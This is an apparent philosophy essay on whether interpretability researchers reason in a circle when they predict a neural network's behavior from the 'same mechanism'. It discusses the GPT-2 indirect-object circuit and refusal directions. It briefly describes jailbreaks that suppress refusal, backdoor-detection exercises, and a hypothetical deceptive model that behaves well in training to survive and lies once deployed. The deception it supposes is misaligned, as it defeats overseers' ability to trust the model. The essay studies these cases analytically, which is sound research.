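# Is "same mechanism, so same behavior" circular? How mechanisms in neural networks are individuated

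## What is a mechanism, and how is one picked out in a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal parts. This style of explanation comes from biology. A physiologist explains how a muscle contracts by describing its filaments and ions and the order in which they act on one another, and an interpretability researcher hopes to explain in much the same way how a language model finishes a sentence or refuses a request. Philosophers of science have studied this style of explanation closely since the 1990s. Most of that work comes from a school called the new mechanism, whose members hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something. That claim bears on an argument about how AI models will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

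Suppose a chatbot refuses every harmful request in a test set. Nobody can test every possible harmful request, so it might still comply with some of the others. Researchers then find a few components inside the model that produce the refusals. The model complies with harmful requests when they switch these components off, and refuses even harmless ones when they force them on. The researchers infer that the model will also refuse untested harmful requests, because the same components will be at work. This is the same-mechanism inference, in which one concludes that a behavior will occur on a new input because the mechanism that produced it on tested inputs is at work there too.

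Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend the general idea behind it. They argue that exhaustive testing is often infeasible because there are too many possible inputs, but that someone who knows how a system's parts work together can anticipate what it will do in novel situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example is good but limited, because it supports the prediction that a certain kind of mistake can happen, whereas the chatbot's developers want to know that a good behavior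 will keep happening across a huge range of requests.

Inferring the same behavior from the same mechanism may also be circular, depending on how researchers pick out the mechanism. If they pick it out by the behavior, then saying that the same mechanism is at work may already be saying that the behavior will occur.

### The minimal definition and Glennan's Law

The new mechanists proposed rival definitions over about a decade. *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation* (Glennan, 1996) gave one of the first, defining a mechanism underlying a behavior as a complex system that produces the behavior through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organization, and whose orchestrated functioning is responsible for one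 or more phenomena.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism as a set of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". Most of the field has since adopted this "minimal" definition, in which the phenomenon is a behavior or capacity. "Responsible for" can mean several things, but for a system that turns inputs into outputs, the natural reading is that the parts lie between the two and turn one into the other. "Organized" excludes mere heaps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, with a mantle clock, which stops if its parts are swapped around.

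Glennan and others made the minimal definition minimal by leaving out function and regularity. A mechanism therefore need not serve any purpose, and it may work only once or only now and then. Under this definition, finding the chatbot's mechanism for refusal doesn't guarantee anything about how it will handle the next request. Readers may assume it does if they have in mind some of the older definitions, which required a mechanism to produce its changes regularly.

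The link to a phenomenon survived every revision. Philosophers call the principle that all mechanisms are mechanisms for some phenomenon Glennan's Law. Glennan argued that nobody can so much as pick out a mechanism before saying what it does. The idea goes back at least to the biologist Stuart Kauffman in the early 1970s.

Relevance to the phenomenon therefore fixes a mechanism's boundaries. The philosopher Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, illustrates this with muscle contraction. When a nerve signal arrives, a store inside the muscle fiber releases calcium ions. The calcium binds to a protein called troponin, which shifts another protein off the binding sites on the actin filaments, and the heads of the myosin filaments can then bind there. Kaiser shows that the boundary of this mechanism differs from the fiber's membrane. The mechanism includes neurotransmitters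 outside the membrane and excludes many things inside it that contribute only to the fiber's other activities. Explaining a different behavior would require drawing the boundary afresh. Most new mechanists add that the boundary is still not arbitrary, because once an investigator has settled on a phenomenon, it is a matter of fact which parts are relevant to it.

### Membership and sameness

To individuate a mechanism is to answer two separate questions. The question of membership is which parts belong to the mechanism, and the question of sameness is whether the mechanism at work on one occasion is also the one at work on another. Someone could list every part that made a chatbot refuse a request on Monday and still not know whether the same mechanism made it refuse a different request on Tuesday.

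Glennan's Law mainly helps decide what belongs to a mechanism. The same-mechanism inference also requires a way to decide whether two mechanisms are the same, and philosophers have less to offer on that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one can sort mechanisms into kinds by their phenomena, by their parts, by what the parts do, by how the parts fit together, or by how the whole arrangement came about. Two mechanisms can be alike in one of these respects and differ in another. Some new mechanists conclude that there is no uniquely correct level of detail for judging whether two mechanisms are the same. An investigator has to choose a level first, but whether the mechanisms are the same at that level is then a matter of fact.

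### What there is to point at inside a network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. The model computes logits using its weights and activations. It learns the weights during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the intermediate values it computes anew for each input.

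A useful standard for "same mechanism" must require more than identical weights but less than identical activations. For example, it could require that the same components play the same roles. The weights are identical on every occasion, so if identical weights were enough, a model that refused one request and complied with another would have used the same mechanism both times, and the inference from same mechanism to same behavior would be worthless. Activations almost never repeat exactly, so if they had to be identical, hardly any two requests would share a mechanism.

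A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as a unit, such as a single neuron, an attention head or a direction in activation space. An attention head is a small sub-unit that copies information from one token's position in the text to another's; researchers say that it "attends to" the positions it draws from. The activations at one point in a network form a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern across that list, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

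Researchers disagree about which of these units to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that neurons and heads often don't match any role a person can describe, so researchers look for more abstract units. A popular tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, re-describes a model's activations in terms of "features". It finds more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and there is no principled way to say which list is right. Many researchers treat this as a technical problem to solve, but Williams and colleagues think it may not be a problem, because a network, like an organism, may have no single correct division into parts. If they are right, we can't say which parts belong to a mechanism until someone specifies what counts as a part.

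Researchers find out what a component does by intervening, which means setting its value from outside and observing what changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, either crudely, by setting its output to zero, or more gently, by replacing the output with its average over many inputs. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input, records a component's activation, and inserts it while the model runs on a different input. If the model's answer moves toward its answer for the first input, the component was carrying information that mattered to the answer. Williams and colleagues note that in both methods the researcher infers the component's role from the effect on the model's behavior.

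*Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety across languages, summarizes research on refusal in real models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal. Ablating it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. This is very close to the evidence in the imagined chatbot case. In 2025, however, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal marking of a request as harmful is separable from its refusal. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training) suppress the refusal but leave the marking in place.

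Whether refusal has one mechanism or several depends on the level of detail an investigator chooses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals because the model lacks an ability, and refusals because the request was unclear. The directions differed, and safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. When the directions were ablated, other refusal components remained. An investigator who relies on the addition experiment will say that one mechanism produces every refusal, while one who relies on the ablation experiment will say that there are several with a common core. Neither is mistaken about the network, but an inference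 from tested refusals to untested ones will look stronger if all refusals are counted as one mechanism.

### How a circuit is found

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to be responsible for the network's behavior on some task. In interpretability research, it is the closest thing to what the new mechanists call a mechanism. The classic example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that was tiny even by 2022 standards, and they believed theirs was the largest attempt up to then to reverse-engineer a natural behavior of a language model from end to end. The study is unusually well documented, and it shows how much the behavior affects which components and connections end up in the circuit. It affects them through the task, the dataset, the score and the rule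 for stopping.

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They chose this task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Their choice of task determined which behavior the circuit would be a circuit for, which is Glennan's Law in practice. Nothing inside GPT-2 small separates indirect object identification from the rest of what the model does with names.

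To make the task measurable, Wang and colleagues built a dataset by writing 15 sentence templates and filling them with random names, places and objects. In every sentence the subject gives something to the other person. Strictly, then, these sentences are the input domain of the phenomenon they explained, the set of inputs over which it is said to hold.

They also needed a second dataset to average over, because they ablated each head by replacing its output with an average. They used the same templates with three unrelated names in place of the usual two, so that no name occurs twice. If they had averaged over the original sentences, each head's average would have kept the information that some name is repeated, which the task depends on. Averaging over the three-name sentences removes that information but keeps whatever the two datasets have in common, such as the template's grammar and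 the fact that a certain word is a name. The ablation could therefore miss a head that only registered that a word is a name, because choosing these comparison sentences meant treating that job as background.

**The score** was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. It gave the correct name an average probability of only 49 percent, since many other words could come next. How good the model looks therefore depends on the measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which marked each answer right or wrong, put the model's accuracy at 79.7 percent. The gap from 99.3 percent presumably reflects both stricter marking and different prompts. The score also affects which heads look important. A head that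 raised the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount would make the model much more likely to say a name, but it would not change the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output using a refined form of activation patching, which they called path patching. For one head at a time, they replaced the signal it sent along a chosen path with the signal it would have sent on the three-name sentence, then checked whether the logit difference fell.

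Three heads near the end of the network had a large direct effect. The researchers called them name movers because they attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. Next they looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary rather than John, and found four heads that reduce their attention to the repeated name. Heads one step further back detect the repetition. Some of these were induction heads, which researchers already knew could continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text. Here their output instead pointed to where John's name first appeared, so what a component does in one mechanism is a poor guide to what it does in another.

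When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that normally do little or none of this work had taken over. Wang and colleagues added the eight strongest to the circuit as "backup name movers". Whether these heads belong there depends on the phenomenon being explained. The case for including them is weak if the phenomenon is what GPT-2 small does when nobody interferes with it, but clear if it includes getting the right answer after damage. The backup heads also make it harder to say when two mechanisms are the same, because the intact and damaged models give the same answer but use different heads to carry the name to the output.

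**The rule for stopping** determines when the list of heads is long enough. Wang and colleagues used three criteria. The simplest is faithfulness, which compares the whole model $M$ with the circuit $C$, meaning the model with every attention head outside the circuit ablated. If $F$ is the average logit difference, the circuit is faithful when $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For their final circuit the gap was 0.46, and the whole model's average logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

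If faithfulness were the only criterion, a simpler circuit would have sufficed. It left out the backup heads and two heads that push *against* the correct answer, yet its gap was only 0.1, and it kept about 97 percent of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because of their second criterion, completeness. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits side by side, either of which can do the job. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the other. The test for completeness is to remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the whole model and check that the two still behave alike, meaning that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ stays small for every choice of $K$. When the researchers removed heads at random or a class at a time, the simpler circuit failed and the larger one passed.

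Nobody can try every set, so the researchers searched for the most damaging ones. For some of these, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. The researchers concluded that their circuit fails the hardest tests. The third criterion, minimality, is that every head in the circuit should make a difference in some setting. Each head in this circuit accounted for at least 1 percent of the original logit difference.

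The result was a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1 percent, counting each head separately at each position in the sentence. Counted simply as heads, the circuit includes 18 percent of GPT-2 small's 144. The researchers left the network's other main type of layer, the multilayer perceptrons, intact. When they ablated all of these except the first, the model could no longer do the task. "The circuit for indirect object identification" therefore means the attention heads that matter to this score, on these sentences, by these criteria, with the rest of the machinery working.

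Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict something that their dataset did not contain. If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, then repeating both names should make it err more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives away the milk, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of the trick without the circuit, and that on the altered sentences the heads behaved in ways that their analysis did not cover. Later researchers tested the circuit on changed prompts more systematically. Still, the result is some evidence that the circuit is not an invention, because it helped to predict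 a failure of the behavior that had been used to define it.

### How circuits are found now

Since 2022, many researchers have switched from whole attention heads to sparse features when describing a model's workings. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used sparse features to study the same task in GPT-2 small again. Researchers have also begun to give interpretability work to AI agents and to evaluate how well the agents do it.

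An agent that has read about the old circuit can describe it without running any experiments, so a correct description is weak evidence that the agent could find a new circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 fluently describes the circuit, with its name movers, induction heads, and heads that suppress the subject's name. GPT-5 also refers the reader to published head numbers and wrongly credits the original study to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

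Even with better tools, a researcher who works with features, or who leaves the search to an agent, still has to name a task, collect inputs, pick a score and decide when to stop. These four choices are harder for refusal than they were for Mary and John. A model may lecture the user and then give half of what the user asked for, and the researcher has to decide whether that counts as a refusal before the search can start.

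## In what sense is "same mechanism, so same behavior" circular?

Researchers proposed the same-mechanism inference before they had good tools for it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, took GPT-3's arithmetic as its example. After seeing a few sums of small numbers, GPT-3 usually got a new one right. The report suggested finding the mechanism by which it adds and then looking for that mechanism when the model solves word problems. Finding it there would make researchers more confident in predicting the answers, while not finding it would give them reason to doubt that the model was really adding. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) turned this into a two-stage procedure. Researchers first identify the mechanisms a model uses to solve a task correctly on familiar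 data. They then predict whether it will get an unfamiliar input right by checking whether it implements the same mechanisms there.

The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Mechanism K produced behavior B on the tested inputs.
2. K is at work on a new input, x.
3. So B will occur on x.

The suspicion of circularity comes from Glennan's Law. If K is by definition a mechanism *for* B, then anyone who says that K is at work on x seems to have said already that B will occur there. Nobody appears to have pressed this charge against interpretability in print, so the argument is a reconstruction. The nearest published discussion is by Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, who asks what it means to say that two models have the "same" circuit and whether a shared function is enough. (Critics have also accused Glennan of explaining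 causation by mechanisms whose parts already interact causally, but that objection, which *Mechanist Explanation* discusses, is a separate one.)

### What "at work" could mean

Suppose "K is at work on x" means "K is producing B on x". Then the premise is true only if B occurs on x. The argument is valid but useless to anyone who doesn't yet know whether the chatbot will refuse.

Researchers don't usually use "the same mechanism" to mean "the same behavior". The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has published a list of cases in which one behavior has two possible mechanisms. In one, a language model writes that a character screams. It might do so because it represents her as scared or because it represents her as excited. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* poses the research problem of telling such mechanisms apart by looking inside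 the model. This problem wouldn't exist if mechanisms were the same by definition whenever they produced the same behavior.

The claim can still become circular if we label mechanisms by function. Trott calls function the minimal standard for saying that two circuits are the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. Whether this makes the claim circular depends on whether the function belongs to a component or to the whole model. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He identified them by averaging, over each sentence, the share of attention that a head directs from each token to the one before it. This measurement doesn't require knowing the model's output, and Trott notes that it doesn't show what the heads contribute to that output. "The refusal mechanism", by contrast, names parts of a model after what the whole model does. When a researcher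 reports that the refusal mechanism was active on x, it's not obvious whether she measured some components or saw the model refuse.

Now suppose K is whatever produced B in the tests. The whole network fits that description, and it runs on every input, including successful jailbreaks. Both premises are then true of a request that the model complies with, but the conclusion is false. So on this reading the argument is invalid rather than circular.

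Minimality, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists among the standard criteria for a circuit, rules out counting the whole network as one. But researchers measure minimality by ablating components on the inputs they have, so it also excludes components needed only for other inputs. It also doesn't guarantee that only one candidate remains. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that more than one circuit could reproduce a network's behavior, and more than one algorithm could be matched to the same network. If several circuits account for B on the tested inputs, "the mechanism that produced B" doesn't specify which of them has to be at work on x, where their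 outputs may differ.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar limit on claims about refusal. The paper argues that if changing a model's activations changes its refusal rate, this supports the claim that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold for new jailbreaks.

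The inference is better when K has its own description, such as "these heads read from these positions and pass the information to those heads", because premise 2 is then a factual claim about what happens inside the network on x and could be false. Such a description could include many features. Besides function, Trott lists a component's position in the network, when it develops during training, how it relates to other components, and where it lies in the space of possible weights. Components can match on one of these features and differ on another. For example, across nine training runs at each of four model sizes, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but not reliably in the same layers. Someone who describes K by its parts and their organization therefore has to say which features count.

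This description removes the circularity, but the conclusion no longer follows from the two premises alone. The argument needs two more:

- Parts organized in this way yield B on inputs like x.
- Nothing else in the network interferes on x.

Either can be false. For instance, when both names are repeated, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small no longer picks out the right name. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal is an example of interference. A researcher who had checked only that the model marked the request as harmful would wrongly predict that it would refuse.

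*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) gives an example of an argument without the first of these added premises. The study treats a circuit as the set of units that a group of problems engages. It reports that overlap between the circuits for two formats correlates with generalization from one format to the other. The researchers say that they have no theory of why this happens and can't tell from the units what computation the model performs. Their prediction is ordinary induction from a correlation, so it isn't circular, and its reliability depends on the sample.

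The claim about "inputs like x" covers x too, so the premises still contain the conclusion, but only in the sense that the premises of any valid argument do. What matters is how the researcher supports the general claim. If she infers it from what each part does, she can support it without having seen the model's response to x. If her only support is that B has occurred on every similar input so far, she is relying on behavioral testing, and the mechanism adds no support.

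### The input domain

Inferring a model's behavior on a new input from "same mechanism" is circular if the phenomenon's input domain includes that input, and unsupported if it doesn't. Suppose the phenomenon is a chatbot's refusal of the 500 harmful requests in a test set. A mechanism for that phenomenon is a mechanism for what happens on those 500 requests, and nothing follows about request 501. Suppose instead that the phenomenon is the chatbot's refusal of harmful requests in general. If request 501 is harmful, then claiming that the chatbot exhibits this phenomenon already assumes that it will refuse request 501.

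Treating the phenomenon as a single event instead of a set of inputs doesn't help. Kaiser describes a realist view on which each particular phenomenon has its own particular mechanism. On that view, the mechanism behind Monday's refusal can't also be at work on Tuesday. Only another mechanism of the same type can, and to say which phenomenon that type is responsible for, one has to choose a domain again.

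Interpretability researchers run into both sides of this dilemma. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports a common assumption that a model will succeed at a generalization task if and only if it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task. If "implements" means that the model gives the algorithm's answer on every input in the task, the assumption is trivially true, because the definition already includes success on the new inputs. The paper's two-stage procedure avoids this because researchers identify the mechanism on familiar data, then check for it separately on each new input.

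*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers mechanisms identified on a narrow set of inputs. Researchers often match a variable in a simple causal model, such as "these two shapes are the same", to a pattern of activations in a network, but the network may realize that variable only on the inputs they used to locate it. The paper argues that the match is a guide to unobserved behavior only if the network can fit an open-ended range of inputs to the same template, and that this is likely when the algorithm is encoded in a way that is native to how the network works. This seems right, but it replaces a gap in the definition with an empirical condition that researchers have to check, and checking it may itself be circular. The paper notes that some philosophers think we are justified in saying that a system represents something only when the supposed representation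 is pivotal to how the system generalizes. By that standard, researchers would need evidence of generalization before they could claim to have found the variable.

The best response to the dilemma is to treat the wide domain as a hypothesis. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a language model's recall of facts, which could be studied separately for geography, politics and literature. The paper recommends looking for what stays the same across all three, because researchers *hypothesize* that one general capability underlies them. Someone who has studied only geography can conjecture that the phenomenon is factual recall and predict that the same parts will retrieve facts about literature. She can find out that she was wrong, because she hasn't assumed that the model will get the literature questions right.

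New mechanists are used to revising phenomena in this way. Kaiser cites Bechtel and Richardson's observation that findings about a mechanism can force scientists to "reconstitute the phenomenon". If the parts that retrieve capital cities have nothing in common with the parts that retrieve the names of novelists, then "factual recall" is probably two phenomena. But a researcher could also revise a phenomenon to save a failed prediction.

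### When every failure is "a different mechanism"

Suppose the researchers find the refusal components active on x and predict a refusal, but the chatbot complies. They might say that the refusal mechanism can't really have been at work and that some other mechanism must have handled the request. This could well be true. If a jailbreak suppresses the refusal direction, for example, researchers can measure the suppression and would be right to say the mechanism was disrupted.

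The claim becomes circular when the failure to refuse is the *only* reason for saying that the mechanism was different. No result could then count against "same mechanism, so same behavior", because every exception would be put down to a different mechanism. The claim would also give no reason to expect a refusal on the next request, since we'd have to see the model's answer to know which mechanism was at work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count an explanation as a valid mechanistic one only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it yields testable predictions, so an explanation defended in this way would not meet their criterion.

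It's easy to do this by accident, because there is often more than one reasonable way to describe a mechanism. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that predicts videos but is trying to maximize the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it works out that it has to in order to survive, but once deployed it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. The center hopes that different mechanisms explain the variation in its outputs in the two cases, even though the same parts of the model are involved. In training, the outputs vary because the model's beliefs vary while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In deployment, they vary with its strategy. But one could also say that in both cases a single mechanism consults a model of the world and picks whatever output leads to the most paperclips. Described that way, the same mechanism produced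 honesty in training and lies in deployment, so "same mechanism, so same behavior" is false.

I don't think either description is wrong.

The finer one is more useful for catching the lies, but a researcher who switches to it only after seeing the lies has not predicted them.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this danger in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, which considers the conjecture that an efficient procedure can always tell sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart. Its hardest case is a test for prime numbers that goes back to Fermat. The test picks a random number $a$ smaller than the number $n$ being tested, divides $a^n$ by $n$, and passes $n$ if the remainder is $a$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A prime passes because it is prime, and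 561 passes because of coincidences among its factors, so one behavior seems to have two mechanisms. Better tests can separate the two, so this isn't a counterexample to the conjecture. But the post says that "distinct mechanisms" is hard to define, and that people who debate the question therefore risk "gerrymandering categories" to avoid engaging with an example. It puts the chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough for the center's purposes at about 20 percent.

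One way to prevent gerrymandering is to make people commit in advance. The Alignment Research Center suggests an exercise in which someone trains a model to behave normally on clean data and to output large numbers on special "backdoor" inputs. The model then has two mechanisms by design, and it is easy to tell whether a detection method works. In a harder version, the defender has to choose a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. Researchers who make the same-mechanism inference could likewise say which internal measurements will count as K being at work before they see what the model does with x.

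### Three kinds of circularity

People use "circular" for at least three different faults, and an argument can have one of them without the others.

A definition is circular if it defines a term by means of itself, or if two terms are defined by means of each other. Glennan's Law identifies a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces, but this isn't circular, because anyone can recognize a phenomenon such as a refusal without knowing its mechanism. It would be circular only if we also defined a refusal as whatever the refusal mechanism produces.

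The Alignment Research Center comes close to such a definition on purpose. It imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In training, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A robber could make it appear for another reason, by tampering with the cameras or leaving a fake. The center proposes to find the normal reason for the diamond's appearance and check whether it still applies on a new input. If the robber does something and the diamond still appears for the normal reason, the center thinks it plausible to define what he did as "not stealing the diamond". This definition is harmless if researchers can identify the normal reason without first settling whether he stole the diamond. The center says it doesn't yet have an adequate notion of explanation, so it hasn't yet shown that they can.

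Explanatory circularity occurs when someone explains B by citing K, and all they can say about K is that it produces B. The standard example is the doctor who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This is a problem if the aim is to explain B, but it may be less of a problem if the aim is only to predict B.

An argument is epistemically circular when the only way to find out whether a premise is true is to first find out whether the conclusion is true. This defeats the purpose of the same-mechanism inference, which is to learn what the model will do on x before seeing it. The problem can arise even when the mechanism is well defined. Suppose researchers describe K entirely in terms of attention heads, but their only test of whether those heads are at work on x is to ablate them and see whether the refusal disappears. They have to see the model refuse before they can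 run the test. Philosophers of science call a related problem the extrapolator's circle.

Knowing the behavior first is fine when the goal is to learn about the mechanism. A talk on *Heuristic Arguments* describes a method for inputs on which a model is already known to score well. Researchers look for features of the model's activations that explain its good performance on the training data, then check whether those features are enough to predict its good performance on the new input. If they aren't, the model probably did well for a different reason, and the researchers flag the input as anomalous. This is a sensible way to detect anomalies, but it doesn't follow that the method could predict what a model will do on an input it hasn't been run on.

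### A definition that builds the behavior in

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) explicitly defines sameness of mechanism by behavior. It studies image classifiers that do equally well on a dataset but rely on different features. In many photographs the background is correlated with the object, so one model can learn to recognize the object's shape while another learns to recognize the background. Only the model that relies on shape is likely to keep classifying images correctly when the background changes.

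Their definition starts from attributes of the input, such as shape and background. For each attribute $i$, they imagine an intervention $A_i$ that changes it and leaves the others alone. A model with weights $\theta$ is invariant to $A_i$ if changing the attribute doesn't increase its loss, which is the score for how wrong its answers are on average. If $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ is the set of interventions to which the model is invariant, two models are "mechanistically similar" when

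$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_1) = \mathcal{I}(\theta_2).$$

The definition doesn't mention neurons, attention heads or any other component. Researchers apply it by changing the inputs and measuring how well the models do. So it would be plainly circular to argue that two models are mechanistically similar and *therefore* that both will withstand a change of background if either does, because that conclusion is one of the facts that make them mechanistically similar.

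The definition also constrains behavior less than it seems to. It concerns average loss, so two similar models can give different answers to the same picture, and two models that both fail when the background changes can fail in different ways. It is also relative to a list of interventions and doesn't cover changes outside that list, which is the narrow side of the input-domain dilemma.

The inference does extend to some untested cases. Lubana and colleagues state that a model that is invariant to each of two interventions is also invariant to both at once. But their framework assumes that the attributes vary independently. Suppose instead that three clues agree in every training image, and that a model goes by majority vote. Scrambling any one clue would leave its answers unchanged, but scrambling two could change them. Networks do contain redundant parts, such as the backup heads in GPT-2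 small.

The definition is still useful for its purpose, as the experiments show. The researchers took images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and added a small box whose position indicated the correct class. In one setting, 60 percent of the training images had a box. They then fine-tuned the model on 2,500 images without boxes, which one might expect to stop it from relying on them. On clean test images, the model scored 75.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.1 percent after a new method they had designed to change the mechanism. Tested only on clean images, the two models would have seemed much alike. But when the researchers put the boxes in random positions, the first model's accuracy fell to 23.6 percent, while the second's stayed at 73.4 percent.

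This shows that models can behave alike on tested inputs and very differently on new ones. But the researchers learned that the mechanisms differed, in their sense of "mechanism", by running the models on the altered images, so they did not predict the difference in behavior from the mechanisms.

They also propose a link between mechanistic similarity and something that one can measure without altering any images. Take the weights of two models that both do well on a dataset, and move in a straight line from one to the other:

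$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each point on the line is itself a model. Sometimes all of these models do well too, and sometimes the loss rises along the way, which researchers call a barrier. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if there is a barrier between them even after accounting for ways to reorder a network's neurons without changing what it computes. They show this for a simple network with one hidden layer and report supporting experiments on larger ones. For example, when they fine-tuned with a high learning rate, a barrier appeared between the old model and the new one, and the new one no longer relied on the boxes.

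The conjecture isn't circular. The definition of mechanistic similarity doesn't guarantee that a barrier between two sets of weights comes with a difference in how the models respond to altered images, so the experiments could have found a barrier without such a difference. But the conjecture would only let researchers infer *different* mechanisms from a barrier. The researchers say that two models with no barrier between them may still be mechanistically dissimilar, so the absence of a barrier isn't enough to establish the shared mechanism that "same mechanism, so same behavior" requires.

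## Can something defined by its effect still explain or predict that effect?

Molière's last play, *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), ends with a mock examination for would-be doctors. The examiners ask a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that opium contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they congratulate him. Explaining a chatbot's refusal by citing "the refusal mechanism" could be just as empty if all anyone can say about the mechanism is that it makes the chatbot refuse.

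The candidate's answer contains a little information. It implies that the opium put the patient to sleep, rather than the wine he took it with or the late hour, and that could be false. But anyone who asks why opium makes people sleep already knows that the opium is responsible.

The new mechanists reject explanations of this sort. They call a model "purely phenomenal" if it only redescribes what a system does, and they deny that such a model explains anything, however accurate it is. Of the definitions of mechanism collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Woodward's from 2002 is the most explicit about what a better model should provide. It should show how the overall output would vary if someone changed a component or its input. The dormitive virtue has no components to change, but a pharmacologist can say that morphine, opium's main active ingredient, binds to particular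 receptors in the brain. She can then predict that a drug that occupies those receptors first will stop the opium from working, as naloxone does.

The rule concerns explanation, and purely phenomenal models often predict well. People can forecast the tides at a harbor from past records without knowing what causes them. Similarly, if a pharmacist tells you that a syrup has a dormitive virtue, you can predict that it will make you sleepy.

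But someone had to find out that the syrup has this virtue. Presumably a person drank from that bottle, or another bottle of the same syrup, and fell asleep. To apply that result to your dose, the pharmacist has to identify the two doses as the same substance by their source or chemistry. She can't do so by assuming that both cause sleep, because you are asking whether yours will.

### Must a cause be logically independent of its effect?

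In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought a similar fault prevented a person's reasons from causing his actions. One of them, A. I. Melden, argued in *Free Action* that a cause must be "logically distinct from the alleged effect". Take a driver who raises his arm because he wants to signal a turn. We can't say what his desire is without mentioning signaling, so the desire isn't logically distinct from the signaling, and Melden concluded that it isn't a cause. If this argument worked, it would also show that no mechanism could cause its own phenomenon, because one can't identify a mechanism without saying what it does (Glennan's Law).

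Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) defends the ordinary view that the beliefs and desires that make sense of an action also cause it. Davidson answers Melden with an example. Suppose that event A caused event B. Then A is the cause of B, so we can replace "A" with "the cause of B" and get "The cause of B caused B". Once we grant that B had a cause, this sentence is analytic, meaning that its truth follows from its wording. But we've changed only the wording, so A is still the same event and it still caused B.

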